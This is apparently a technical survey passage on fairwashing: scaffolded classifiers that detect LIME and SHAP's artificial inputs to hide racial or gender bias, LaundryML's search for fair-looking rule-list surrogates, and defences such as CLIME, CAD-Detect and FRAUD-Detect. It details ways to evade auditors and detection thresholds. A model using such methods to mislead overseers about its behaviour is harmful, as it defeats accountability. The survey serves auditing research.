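The regulator can query only the combined model $e$. To train the detector, the company copies a sample of real records, alters the copies in the same way the explainer does, labels the originals "real" and the copies "artificial", and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Slack and colleagues used a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees.

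Slack and colleagues made $f$ as discriminatory as possible. On COMPAS it predicted a high risk of reoffending for every African-American defendant and a low risk for everyone else. On German Credit it decided by gender alone. The innocuous classifier for COMPAS used one or two columns of random zeros and ones that they had added to the data, uncorrelated with race. For German Credit it used the loan rate as a percentage of income.

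Before the attack, both explanation methods ranked the protected feature first, which was correct because $f$ used nothing else. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment in *SHLIME* and got nearly identical results. The table shows how often the attack removed the protected feature from first place on held-out records.

| Dataset and innocuous classifier | LIME | SHAP |
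|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, one random feature | 100% | 84% |
| COMPAS, two random features | nearly all | 67% |
| German Credit, loan rate | 91% | 85% |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, while the coefficient for the random feature went from 0 to 0.42.

The results for SHAP are less certain than those for LIME. When Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja ran the attack on COMPAS with one random feature, LIME never ranked race first, but SHAP ranked it first for 43% of defendants, compared with about 16% in the original experiment.

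The SHAP version also made the company's decisions less discriminatory, because its detector misclassified some real people as artificial and passed them to $\psi$. It agreed with $f$ on 91% of COMPAS cases and 80% of German Credit cases, while the LIME version reproduced every decision of $f$ on the test data.

Slack and colleagues then varied the quality of the detector on COMPAS, measured by its F1 score. This score combines the share of flagged inputs that are artificial with the share of artificial inputs that are flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. LIME kept ranking race first until the F1 score was fairly high, but the attack nearly always succeeded above about 0.8. SHAP began to give misleading rankings at about 0.45, but race fell in its rankings gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely.

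Changing the explainer's settings did not help the auditor. The attack on LIME worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed the neighbourhood size or distance measure. A detector trained on SHAP with ten background clusters also worked when the auditor used five or fifteen.

### Why SHAP is harder to fool

According to Slack and colleagues, SHAP resists this attack because of local accuracy, which requires its scores to account exactly for the model's output on the real input. That output comes from the biased classifier. LIME treats the output as one data point among many, and the fitted line can miss it.

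The effect is easy to calculate for a perfect detector. The combined model then equals $\psi$ on every artificial input and differs from it only at the real input $x$. As SHAP reveals the features one by one, the difference $f(x)-\psi(x)$ appears only when the last feature becomes known. Each feature comes last in $1/M$ of the possible orders, so

$$\phi_j(e)=\phi_j(\psi)+\frac{f(x)-\psi(x)}{M}$$

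where $\phi_j(\psi)$ is the score that feature $j$ would have if $\psi$ made all the decisions. Suppose there are ten features, $f(x)=1$, $\psi(x)=0$, and $\psi$ returns 1 for half of the background cases. If $\psi$ uses one random feature, that feature scores −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4, while race and the other eight features each score 0.1. If $\psi$ uses two random features and answers 1 only when they differ, the −0.5 is split between them. Each then scores −0.25 + 0.1 = −0.15, only slightly larger in size than the 0.1 for race. A few detection errors could put race back in first place, which fits the lower success rate with two random features.

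SHAP's artificial inputs are also harder to detect, because they keep many of the real person's values. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) measured the detector's accuracy at separating real from artificial inputs, weighting both groups equally. Its accuracy on COMPAS was 99% for LIME's inputs and 82% for SHAP's, and on German Credit it was 99% and 71%. This difficulty in detection probably matters at least as much as local accuracy, since a poor detector exposes the bias to the explainer and sends real people to the wrong classifier.

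### What the attack assumes

The attack works only if the explainer's inputs are distinguishable from real ones. It also assumes that the overseer doesn't inspect the model's internals or probe it with real inputs.

An overseer who could read the code would find two classifiers and a detector. The company might respond by training a single network to imitate all three, a variant Slack and colleagues did not test. With access to the internals, the overseer could also compute abductive explanations, which researchers have tried on scaffolded classifiers. Proofs that LIME was computed correctly would not expose the attack, because the company doesn't interfere with the calculation.

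The classifiers in these experiments predicted high risk for every African-American defendant and for nobody else, so counting their predictions by race on real inputs would have exposed the bias. The experiments therefore show that the attack can deceive an overseer who relies on LIME or SHAP, but not that it can evade an ordinary discrimination audit. A classifier that used race only in borderline cases would be harder to catch by counting.

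### Making the artificial inputs more realistic

The most direct fix is to use artificial inputs that the detector can't distinguish from real ones. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced the samplers in LIME and SHAP with generators that learn from the training data which feature values occur together. The best generator, TreeEnsemble, builds a set of random decision trees and creates new records by following their branches. In the house example, most records it generated near a large house would have a high price.

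They also gave the attacker access to the same generator. This test matters because a company that knows about the repair can retrain its detector. For attacks in which the innocuous classifier used one feature, the table shows the percentage of test cases in which the explanation method ranked the protected feature first. In Communities and Crime, the protected feature is the share of white residents.

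| Method and dataset | Original sampling | TreeEnsemble, old detector | TreeEnsemble, retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, COMPAS | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| LIME, German Credit | 0 | 100 | 92 |
| LIME, Communities and Crime | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP, COMPAS | 43 | 93 | 20 |
| SHAP, German Credit | 10 | 28 | 0 |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime | 18 | 24 | 0 |

On two of the three datasets, the repair to LIME still worked after retraining. The repair was much weaker for SHAP, perhaps because SHAP still inserts generated values into a real record, and the combined record can be unrealistic even when the generated one is realistic. Both repaired methods failed on Communities and Crime. Many of its features are shares of the same population, such as the percentages of white and Asian residents, which must be consistent with one another. The generator is unlikely to reproduce these relationships exactly,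 so the detector can use violations of them to recognise test inputs.

Retraining also means that the company's biased classifier judges fewer real defendants, which these percentages don't show. With the original sampling, the detector sent 98% of real COMPAS defendants to the biased classifier in the attack on LIME, and 80% in the attack on SHAP. After retraining on TreeEnsemble's records, these shares fell to 54% and 43%. SHAP's score of 20% in the table understates how well the repair worked. For more than half of the defendants in that attack, race no longer decided the outcome, so an explanation that didn't rank it first was often correct.

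The choice of generator also matters. With an autoencoder-based generator, LIME never ranked gender first on German Credit, whichever detector the attacker used. For sensitive uses, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend a third explanation method, IME, which estimates the same game-theoretic scores as SHAP but by direct averaging instead of fitting a linear model. Under attack, even with its original sampling, IME ranked the protected feature first in 77% of COMPAS cases and 67% of German Credit cases, but in only 8% of Communities and Crime cases.

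Other researchers have modified SHAP along similar lines. Baniecki and Biecek describe one version that draws replacement values from people similar to the applicant, and another that uses knockoffs, synthetic features built to preserve the correlations in the data. Both resisted the scaffolding attack in their developers' tests. Carmichael and Scheirer caution that it is unclear whether the first version retains SHAP's formal properties.

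Realistic sampling can make it harder to tell which of two correlated features a model uses, even when nobody is cheating. If almost all part-time workers in the data are women, a realistic generator will produce few men who work part-time, so the explainer will have little evidence about whether the model uses gender or part-time work. Unrealistic inputs would separate the two, but the detector catches those inputs. The auditor also needs data to train the generator, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja propose legally requiring companies to provide access to the training data of sensitive models.

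### Restricting the inputs with logical constraints

An auditor can instead write rules for which artificial inputs are acceptable. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, by Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, introduces CLIME, a version of LIME that accepts such rules as logical formulas. One rule for a dataset of bank customers requires students to be unmarried and under 35. CLIME then uses a solver to draw inputs almost uniformly from those that satisfy the rules.

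To counter scaffolding, Shrotri and colleagues required every artificial record to lie within a Hamming distance $h$ of each of the three real records nearest to the one being explained. The Hamming distance is the number of features on which two records differ. LIME alters every feature independently, so its copies usually differ from the original on many features. They expected the detector to classify records with only a few changes as real, so that the biased classifier would produce the prediction.

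The experiment used 200 explanations for each dataset. On the recidivism data, ordinary LIME ranked the innocuous feature first in all 200 cases. CLIME ranked race first in 60% of cases with $h=2$, but at $h=5$ and above it almost always ranked the innocuous feature first. For a classifier without scaffolding, the rankings hardly changed with $h$. An auditor can therefore treat a ranking that changes sharply with the distance $h$ as a warning, even without knowing which ranking is correct.

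The experiment used only discretised data, in which each feature has a limited set of possible values. Counting changed features is less informative for continuous data such as exact income, which differs between almost any two people. The detector was also trained on distant copies. A company that expected CLIME could train its detector on nearby copies instead, and Shrotri and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks may be possible. However, such a detector would have difficulty telling copies from real records, because many records with two changed features describe plausible people.

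Checking the linear model's fidelity would not reveal the attack. $\psi$ determines the model's outputs on the artificial inputs, so an explanation based on $\psi$'s feature can match those outputs almost perfectly.

### Combining LIME and SHAP

A detector trained on one explainer's inputs may fail on another's. Slack and colleagues found that classifiers built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, while those built to deceive SHAP had mixed success against LIME. An auditor who runs both explainers is therefore more likely to use inputs that the detector misses.

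Chauhan and colleagues multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score to produce a single score, called SHLIME. They hoped it would resist mediocre detectors, as LIME does, and decline more gradually against good ones, as SHAP does. On COMPAS, the accuracy of SHLIME's explanations stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then fell gradually.

The SHLIME paper tests its method only against detectors built for LIME or SHAP separately, and acknowledges that this limits the comparison. A company could train one detector on both kinds of artificial input. Multiplying the LIME and SHAP scores is also questionable, since the product is zero whenever either score is. For the COMPAS defendant whose LIME coefficient for race fell to 0, SHLIME would give race a score of 0 even if SHAP had identified it correctly. An auditor looking for hidden discrimination would do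 better to keep the two explanations separate and investigate if either one shows the protected feature.

### Comparing the answers on real and artificial inputs

The remaining repair leaves the artificial inputs distinguishable and looks for the change in the model's behaviour. Carmichael and Scheirer start with real records that the auditor has collected and the model's outputs on them. For any other input, their method, KNN-CAD, finds the most similar real records and checks whether the model treated them in the same way. It assigns the score

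$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}}+d_{\text{other}}}$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is a typical distance to neighbours with the same output and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the corresponding distance to neighbours with a different one. Suppose that the refused neighbours of an artificial applicant lie at a distance of 1 and the approved ones at a distance of 3. A refusal scores 3/4, which is unremarkable. An approval scores 1/4, which suggests that the model may have applied a different rule.

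A second procedure, CAD-Detect, calculates these scores for a set of real inputs and for the explainer's artificial ones. It reports an attack if the artificial inputs have surprising outputs much more often. On COMPAS with SHAP's inputs, the measured difference between the two sets was −0.02 for the biased classifier without scaffolding, and 0.20 or 0.25 with it, depending on the number of innocuous features. With LIME's inputs, the difference was 0.11 without scaffolding and 0.30 with it.

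Across three datasets, CAD-Detect caught every attack without a false alarm with a threshold between 0 and 0.12 for SHAP, or between 0.11 and 0.12 for LIME. The LIME range is narrow because an unscaffolded model on one dataset scored almost as high as a scaffolded model on another. Carmichael and Scheirer identified these ranges from the same experiments, so an auditor who used them on new data might get false alarms.

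Their third procedure, CAD-Defend, is meant to recover the true explanation. It discards artificial inputs whose outputs look anomalous, generates replacements, and fits the explanation to what remains. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how closely LIME's ranking matched the features the model actually used. On COMPAS, the score was 0.31 without scaffolding, 0.10 under the attack with two random features, and 0.31 again with CAD-Defend.

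These procedures require real records representative of the people the model will be used on, which can be expensive to collect. However, KNN-CAD worked almost as well with a tenth of the COMPAS data, and the detection score stabilised after about 1,000 artificial inputs. Carmichael and Scheirer suggest spreading the queries over time to avoid alerting the company with a sudden burst. They did not test a company that uses scaffolding only occasionally.

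Anomaly detection fails when the model has no switch between classifiers. *Crushing the Evidence* (Kumar and Kasyap, 2026) reports that CAD-Detect flagged a stand-in for the scaffolding attack on all four datasets, but missed a model trained to hide a feature without using an input detector. A company could also keep the switch and choose an innocuous classifier that rarely contradicts the biased one. If $\psi$ refused part-time workers and most of them were women, its answers would often match those of real neighbours, so fewer would look anomalous. LIME and SHAP would then report part-time work as the reason, and the auditor would have to ask whether that feature was a proxy for gender.

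## Rules that make an unfair model look fair

A lender can leave a discriminatory model unchanged and describe it with rules that sound acceptable. Rules appeal to overseers because anyone can read a rule such as "refuse if debts exceed a third of income" and check it against an applicant's file.

A rule list can serve as a global surrogate, which covers all applicants. A local rule explains one decision and applies only to cases that meet its conditions. A lender can search thousands of candidate surrogates for a misleading one. Local rules usually come from a fixed procedure, so to mislead with them, the lender has to influence the data the procedure samples or choose which of the resulting rules to show.

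### Local rules and the samples behind them

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor for a model $f$ and an input $x$ as a set of conditions $A$ that $x$ satisfies and that has high precision:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(z\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{f(z)=f(x)\}\bigr]\ \ge\ \tau$$

Here $D(z\mid A)$ is a distribution of altered copies of $x$ that still satisfy $A$. Precision is the share of these copies that receive the same answer as $x$, and the required level $\tau$ is 0.95 in their experiments. Coverage is the probability that a copy satisfies $A$ when it is drawn without requiring $A$ to hold. A rule that listed every fact about an applicant would be perfectly precise but would cover almost nobody, so the method looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that are precise enough. In *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, Lopardo, Precioso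 and Garreau (2023) give an example in which the anchor for a favourable restaurant review is the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

The method estimates a rule's precision by sampling, because nobody can compute it exactly for an arbitrary model. It starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and keeps the ten most promising candidates. When two candidates are too close to rank, it draws more copies. It accepts a rule once the samples give enough confidence that its precision exceeds 0.95. This guarantee is statistical and applies to the altered copies, not to the people who will apply for loans.

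The result therefore depends on who is in the sample. Suppose a model refuses every woman and approves every man, and 96 of every 100 sampled records belong to women. Any rule about income or debts then explains a woman's refusal with 96% precision, even if it leaves out gender, which decides every case. A lender that provides the records could supply such a sample, just as it could choose an all-female reference group for SHAP.

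The lender may also choose which anchors to show. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again. One anchor predicted re-arrest for unmarried black men with one to five previous offences whose crime was not against property. Another predicted no re-arrest for people with no previous offences, no prison violations and a crime not against property. A company that published only the second would conceal the role of race without stating anything false. A typical anchor for this model covered about 5% of cases, and even ten well-chosen ones covered about half, so a company would have many anchors to choose from.

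A literature search found no published test of a scaffolding attack on Anchors, so whether a model could fool the method by recognising its artificial inputs has to be inferred from how it samples. For tabular data, Anchors keeps the values named in the rule and takes the rest of the row from a single record in a validation set. Some of those records already have the rule's values, so the resulting rows are complete records of real people, which no detector can tell from real applicants.

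A company whose biased classifier refuses all women and approves all men might want the rule "income below €25,000" to pass as the reason for a woman's refusal. If 30% of the validation records already meet that condition, and half of these belong to men, then 15% of the copies are unaltered records of men whom the biased classifier approves. The rule's precision cannot exceed 85%, so the method rejects it. A narrower rule gives less protection. If only 4% of records meet it, again half of them men's, unaltered records of men make up 2% of the copies, and a good enough detector could still push the precision to 98%. Anchors for tables is thus probably harder to fool than LIME when its rules are broad, but not necessarily when they are narrow. Carmichael and Scheirer similarly attribute their greater success in defending SHAP to its more realistic copies.

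The text version looks much more vulnerable. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the default software replaces each word outside the rule with a placeholder for an unknown word, with probability one half. A detector would only need to look for the placeholder. If 20 words lie outside the rule, fewer than one in a million copies of the text will have no placeholder.

### What a surrogate's fidelity leaves open

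When an overseer receives a rule list as a surrogate for a complicated model, fidelity is the usual measure of how closely the two match. But a surrogate can have high fidelity and still misrepresent how the model treats two groups.

Suppose a lender's model approves 30 of 50 men (60%) and 20 of 50 women (40%), a gap of 20 percentage points. Demographic parity, a common standard of fairness, requires a gap of zero. The lender explains the model with a rule list that makes the same decisions, except that it approves 10 of the women the model refused. The list approves 30 men and 30 women, so it hides the gap, yet it agrees with the model on 90 of the 100 decisions, a fidelity of 90%.

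The cheapest way to remove a gap is to change decisions only in the smaller group. If that group makes up a share $p$ of applicants and the gap is $\Delta$, a surrogate can show no gap with a fidelity of

$$1-p\,\Delta$$

In the example this is $1-0.5\times 0.2=0.9$. If only 10 of the 100 applicants were women, the lender could hide a gap of the same size by changing two decisions, and fidelity would be 98%. Fidelity is therefore least informative about small minorities. It is also not very informative when approvals are rare. If a model approves 10 of 50 men and no women, the rule "refuse everyone" has a fidelity of 90% and no gap.

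Fidelity does limit how much a surrogate can misstate the gap. On the people used to measure fidelity, a surrogate with fidelity $\varphi$ can be off by at most $(1-\varphi)/p$. If the groups are equal in size and fidelity is 90%, the true gap could be as large as 20 points even when the surrogate shows none. To lower that limit to 2 points, an auditor would have to require 99% fidelity.

Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity cannot establish which features the model uses. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves this with a model that has two inputs, one permitted and one prohibited, which always have the same value. The model uses only the prohibited input and the surrogate uses only the permitted one, but their outputs always match. For example, if all part-time applicants were women and all full-time applicants were men, the rule "reject part-time workers" would produce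 the same decisions as a model that rejected women.

They also prove an approximate version of the result, because real features are rarely interchangeable. Suppose the most faithful surrogate, with no restriction on its features, disagrees with the original model on 1% of cases, and the best complex model without the prohibited features disagrees with it on 2%. Also suppose that removing those features from the rules that explain this second model adds another 1% of disagreement. Then some surrogate without the prohibited features disagrees with the original model on at most $1+2\times 2+1=6\%$ of cases. So if proxies can reconstruct the prohibited feature, a faithful surrogate that looks fair is likely to exist.

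### Searching for a fair-looking rule list

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm for finding such surrogates. In its hypothetical scenario, a company faces complaints about unfair decisions and wants to give a reassuring explanation. In model rationalisation, the company looks for one surrogate that explains the decisions for a group of complainants, the "suing group", while appearing fairer than the model. In outcome rationalisation, it produces a separate explanation for each person who complains.

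Their algorithm, LaundryML, builds on CORELS, an existing method that finds short and accurate rule lists. CORELS searches a tree of possible lists and discards any branch that cannot beat the best list found so far. LaundryML gives it a new quantity to minimise:

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement}+\beta\cdot\text{unfairness}+\lambda K$$

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the list and the model give different decisions, unfairness is the gap in favourable decisions between the groups, and $K$ is the number of rules. The company sets $\beta$ to weight unfairness and $\lambda$ to penalise long lists.

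In the loan example, suppose an honest list that matches the model exactly is as long as the doctored list. With $\beta=0.5$, the honest list scores $0.5\times 0+0.5\times 0.2=0.10$ and the doctored one scores $0.5\times 0.1+0.5\times 0=0.05$. The algorithm therefore selects the doctored list, as it would for any $\beta$ above one third.

After finding the best list, LaundryML removes one of the conditions that the list used, searches again without it, and adds the result to a queue ordered by score. It works through the queue to build a collection of alternatives from which the company can choose.

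Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on random forests trained on Adult, with gender as the protected feature, and COMPAS, with race. For each dataset they tried 12 combinations of $\beta$ and $\lambda$ and generated 50 rule lists for each. They discarded every list with more than half the model's unfairness and kept the remaining one with the highest fidelity. The results for the suing groups were:

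| Dataset | Gap in the model's decisions | Gap in the rule list's decisions | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| COMPAS | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

The rule list for Adult would work as a deception in practice, because it agrees with the model for 91% of people and hides more than half the gap. The COMPAS list disagrees with the model for one defendant in four, so an overseer who required 90% fidelity would reject it.

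Most of these disagreements were not needed to hide anything. Reducing the Adult gap by 7.2 points requires changing at most 3.6% of decisions, because the smaller group cannot be more than half the people. The list disagreed with the model on 9.2% of decisions. The other disagreements probably arose because a short list cannot reproduce a random forest. An auditor who examined individual disagreements would find the deceptive ones mixed with many ordinary errors.

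An audit of the surrogate would also have been misleading. Aïvodji and colleagues ran FairML, a tool that ranks features by their influence on a model's outputs, on both the original model and the surrogate. On Adult, gender ranked second for the random forest and last for the rule list that served as its surrogate. On COMPAS, race ranked fifth for the model and thirteenth for the surrogate. An auditor would therefore need to run FairML on the model itself to see how much these features influence its outputs.

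The outcome rationalisation experiment covered 2,634 women in the Adult data and 285 black defendants in COMPAS. All had received unfavourable predictions, and the model's decisions for people similar to each of them showed a gap of more than 0.05. With $\beta=0.9$, LaundryML found an explanation with no gap for each woman. For each defendant, it found one that at least halved the gap.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the explanation had to agree with the model only about the person who complained. A rule list that refused everybody would meet that requirement for any refused applicant, and it would show no gap between the groups because both would have an approval rate of zero. The applicant could refute it by finding one similar person who got a loan. An overseer could make such explanations harder to produce by also requiring high fidelity for similar applicants.

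A provider can sometimes produce a misleading surrogate without a special algorithm. Goethals and colleagues note that a surrogate depends heavily on its form, such as a decision tree or a linear model, and on how complex the provider allows it to be. A lender could therefore fit several standard surrogates and keep the one that makes its model look fairest.

### New applicants and updated models

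A surrogate tailored to one group of complainants might fail on another. If so, an auditor could expose it by testing it on people the company had not seen. In their first experiments, Aïvodji and colleagues found slightly lower fidelity on new people and suggested that this might make the deception harder to sustain.

Their later work largely removed that hope. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues repeated the attack on Adult, COMPAS, a bank-marketing dataset and records of credit-card customers in Taiwan. They used four kinds of black-box model, four measures of unfairness and three kinds of surrogate: rule lists, decision trees and logistic regressions, which are weighted sums of the features. Each attack took about five minutes on a single processor.

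They looked for surrogates less than half as unfair as the model. The logistic regressions that met this target had fidelities above 92% on Adult, 96% on bank marketing, 90% on credit cards and 81% on COMPAS. The logistic regressions for Adult and COMPAS had similar combinations of fidelity and unfairness on people outside the suing group. Fidelity dropped noticeably in only a minority of cases, so testing for a drop on new people would miss most of the deceptive surrogates.

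This isn't surprising, because fitting a fair-looking surrogate is the same task as training a fair classifier, with the black box's decisions in place of the true outcomes. Any technique that makes fair classifiers generalise better will also help someone build a deceptive surrogate. The credit-card results are less informative than the others because approval rates there differed by only two or three points between groups, so there was little unfairness to hide.

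They also tested whether a surrogate made for one model would fit another, because companies often update their models and an old explanation might stop matching the new decisions. In their main example, a surrogate for a neural network on Adult had 95% fidelity to that network and 93%, 94% and 95% fidelity to three other kinds of model.

That example shows that high fidelity can carry over, but it is weak evidence about deception. Unfairness was measured as the difference between men and women in how often the model wrongly predicted a high income. For the neural network, this difference was about 0.06, and the surrogate only had to reduce it to 0.05. The four models were also trained on the same records and were almost equally accurate, so one would expect them to agree about most people. For some stricter limits and other combinations of models, the transferred surrogates exceeded the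 permitted unfairness.

The 2021 paper proposes a different measure of risk, the range of unfairness possible among surrogates with a given level of fidelity. If surrogates with 95% fidelity can have anything from no gap to a large one, an auditor can learn little about the model from the gap in the company's surrogate. The range was wider on Adult than on COMPAS, which is consistent with the attack's greater success on Adult. The auditor needs the model's actual decisions to compute this range.

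### Whether people believe the rules

Readers seem to find rules easier to use than feature scores, which could make a misleading rule more persuasive. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's behaviour on new cases, answering only when they felt very confident. On the Adult data, students who had seen one anchor (a rule) were right every time they answered and took 13 seconds per prediction, compared with 68% and 28 seconds for those who had seen one LIME explanation (a set of feature scores). Twenty-one of the 26 preferred anchors.

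Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this with law students and a model for bail decisions. The model predicted whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime, using data on about 32,000 defendants released on bail in American state courts. First, 47 students marked which of the 37 features a model should and shouldn't use. They all rejected race and gender. They most wanted it to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

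Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that broke these expectations by using race and gender and ignoring the two favoured features. The model consisted of readable rules, so they could show it directly to some students and test whether people who understood it would accept it. They also generated three sets of rules to explain the model. Their method removes every condition that mentions a prohibited feature before it searches for a faithful explanation, and it can reward explanations that mention favoured features.

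In the main experiment, each of 41 students saw either the model or one explanation and said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the favoured features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the favoured features | 98.2% | 88% |

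All three explanations had nearly the same fidelity, so fidelity cannot account for the difference in trust. In their written reasons, the students also referred mainly to whether race and gender appeared. A warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, did not prevent the effect.

With 41 students in four groups, one student's answer changes their group's percentage by about ten points. The gap between roughly 10% and 70% or more is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between 70% and 88% could be chance. The students had only the rules to consult.

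The rules in this study hide the use of race but probably not its effect. With a fidelity of 98.2%, the gap between the rules' decisions on two racial groups can differ from the model's gap by at most $0.018/p$, where $p$ is the smaller group's share of defendants. If that share were 30%, the difference would be at most six percentage points. An auditor who applied the rules to real defendants and counted the results by race would therefore see any large gap. LaundryML, by contrast, shrinks the gap directly. A company could combine the two methods by forbidding race in the rules and penalising the gap, though it might have to accept lower fidelity.

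Letting people ask their own questions seemed to restore their scepticism. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the remaining six students a tool that could answer questions such as how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to estimate the size of the benefit, but it is plausible that the tool helps, because the company no longer decides which features the explanation may mention.

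### Detecting a fairwashed surrogate

A deceptive surrogate has to make different errors for different groups. In the loan example, all ten errors were approvals of women the model had refused. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference in errors to detect fairwashing.

For each group $a$, let $q_a$ be the share of people whom the model approves. Let $T_a$ be the share of these people whom the surrogate also approves, and $F_a$ the share of refused people whom it wrongly approves. The surrogate's approval rate for the group is then

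$$q_a T_a+(1-q_a)F_a$$

If the surrogate's error rates are the same in both groups, we can drop the subscripts on $T$ and $F$, and the surrogate's gap is $T-F$ times the model's gap. With $T=0.9$ and $F=0.1$, the surrogate approves $0.6\times 0.9+0.4\times 0.1=58\%$ of men and $0.4\times 0.9+0.6\times 0.1=42\%$ of women. Its gap is 16 points, compared with the model's 20, even without any attempt to hide the model's unfairness.

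Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate fairwashing completely while the original model is unfair. Their proof supports a narrower claim, because it excludes surrogates that exaggerate the model's fairness gap, and the effect it describes disappears if fidelity is perfect. It still shows that a surrogate that looks somewhat fairer than the model may be an honest approximation, so an auditor needs more than a smaller gap to prove deception.

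Their detector, FRAUD-Detect, therefore compares the error rates. It collects four numbers for each group, $C_a=[T_a,\,F_a,\,1-F_a,\,1-T_a]$, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two lists, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

$$C_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_i C_{0,i}\,\ln\frac{C_{0,i}}{C_{1,i}}$$

For the honest surrogate with equal error rates, this value is zero. For the doctored rule list, the men's numbers are $[1,0,1,0]$ and the women's are $[1,\tfrac13,\tfrac23,0]$, because the list approves 10 of the 30 women whom the model refused. The result is $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41, with men as group 0, but infinite with women as group 0, because one term then divides by zero. The auditor reports fairwashing if the value exceeds a chosen threshold.

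The method needs only the complainants' data, the decisions they received and the ability to query the surrogate. It does not require access to the model. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested it on decision trees and logistic regressions, but not on rule lists.

In their experiments on COMPAS, the divergence rose as the surrogates hid more of the gap. For decision trees that explained random forests, it averaged 0.15 at what they call 5% fairwashing and 0.23 at 50%, with considerable variation between runs. On the bank-marketing data, the divergence gave the detector almost no evidence of fairwashing. For decision trees that explained AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, it averaged 0.035 at 5% and 0.034 at 50%. The original gap was only about seven points, so the surrogates needed few uneven errors to hide it. These figures show that an auditor cannot use the same threshold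 for every dataset.

A company that knows about the detector can search for the fairest-looking surrogate whose divergence stays below the detection threshold. Shamsabadi and colleagues tried this with logistic regressions. On COMPAS, an AdaBoost model had a gap of 0.214. With the threshold at 0.2, the company could produce a surrogate with no gap and still escape detection, but at 0.1 the smallest gap it could achieve was 0.107, half the true figure.

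They describe the detector as robust to an informed adversary, but this depends on a low threshold, which causes false alarms. In the same setting, surrogates at 5% fairwashing had an average divergence of 0.101. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore flag many surrogates that hide almost nothing, and an informed company could still conceal half the gap.

An auditor who has the data that FRAUD-Detect requires can also count the model's approvals by group, and the company then has no threshold to evade. The count requires a representative sample of applicants, and people who complain are unlikely to provide one. FRAUD-Detect adds evidence that the company's explanation misrepresents the decisions, which may matter in a dispute about the company's honesty.

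Both approaches also assume that the auditor sees the model's genuine decisions, but a company could answer an auditor's queries differently from real users' requests. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with no outside reference cannot detect this kind of fairwashing. It proposes checking the company's answers against a second, trusted source of data. This source may be imperfect, but the power to detect deception depends on its quality, and the paper derives how large an audit must be to compensate. *Auditing Vulnerabilities to Distributional Manipulation Attacks* (2025) studies a similar problem, covering both statistical tests that a supervisor could use, based on distances between distributions, and methods that an audited company could use to optimise its fairwashing.

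## What a verified explanation guarantees

Most of the attacks described so far work either because LIME, SHAP and Anchors estimate a model's behaviour from a sample of its outputs, or because a rule-list surrogate has to match only most of the model's decisions. An abductive explanation has neither weakness, because a solver works from the model's own formula and its proof covers every input in a stated domain.

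### Sufficient sets of features

Let $f$ be the model, $\mathcal{D}$ the domain and $v$ the input whose decision needs explaining. A set $S$ of features is sufficient if

$$\forall x\in\mathcal{D}:\quad \bigl(x_i=v_i \text{ for all } i\in S\bigr)\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=f(v)$$

A set of features $S$ is sufficient for the decision on an input $v$ if every input that matches $v$ on those features gets the same decision. An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set, so removing any feature would break the guarantee.

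*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines the domain by lower and upper limits on each feature. This domain contains every combination of permitted values, including a 19-year-old applicant with thirty years in the same job. The proof must therefore hold for off-distribution inputs as well as for real applicants.

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Shih, Choi and Darwiche, who in 2018 defined explanations as prime implicants. A prime implicant is a minimal set of conditions that makes a logical formula true. Their method worked only for Bayesian network classifiers and first converted the classifier into another representation, which could become exponentially large. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva removed the conversion step in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*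 (2018, formally published in 2019). Their method uses a general-purpose solver to find explanations for any model that can be written as a set of constraints.

Biradar and colleagues illustrate the definition with a simple lending rule. The lender approves an application if

$$(\text{age}>20 \ \wedge\ \text{purpose}=\text{education})\ \vee\ (\text{credit}>700)\ \vee\ (\text{balance}>50{,}000)$$

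An applicant is 30, wants the loan for education, and has a credit score of 750 and a bank balance of 60,000. She meets all three conditions, and any one of them is enough. The decision therefore has three abductive explanations: {age, purpose}, {credit} and {balance}. The set {credit, balance} is also sufficient, but not minimal.

The guarantee applies only to her exact values. The explanation {credit} means that everyone in the domain with a score of 750 gets the loan. It doesn't cover a score of 760 or show that any score above 700 is enough.

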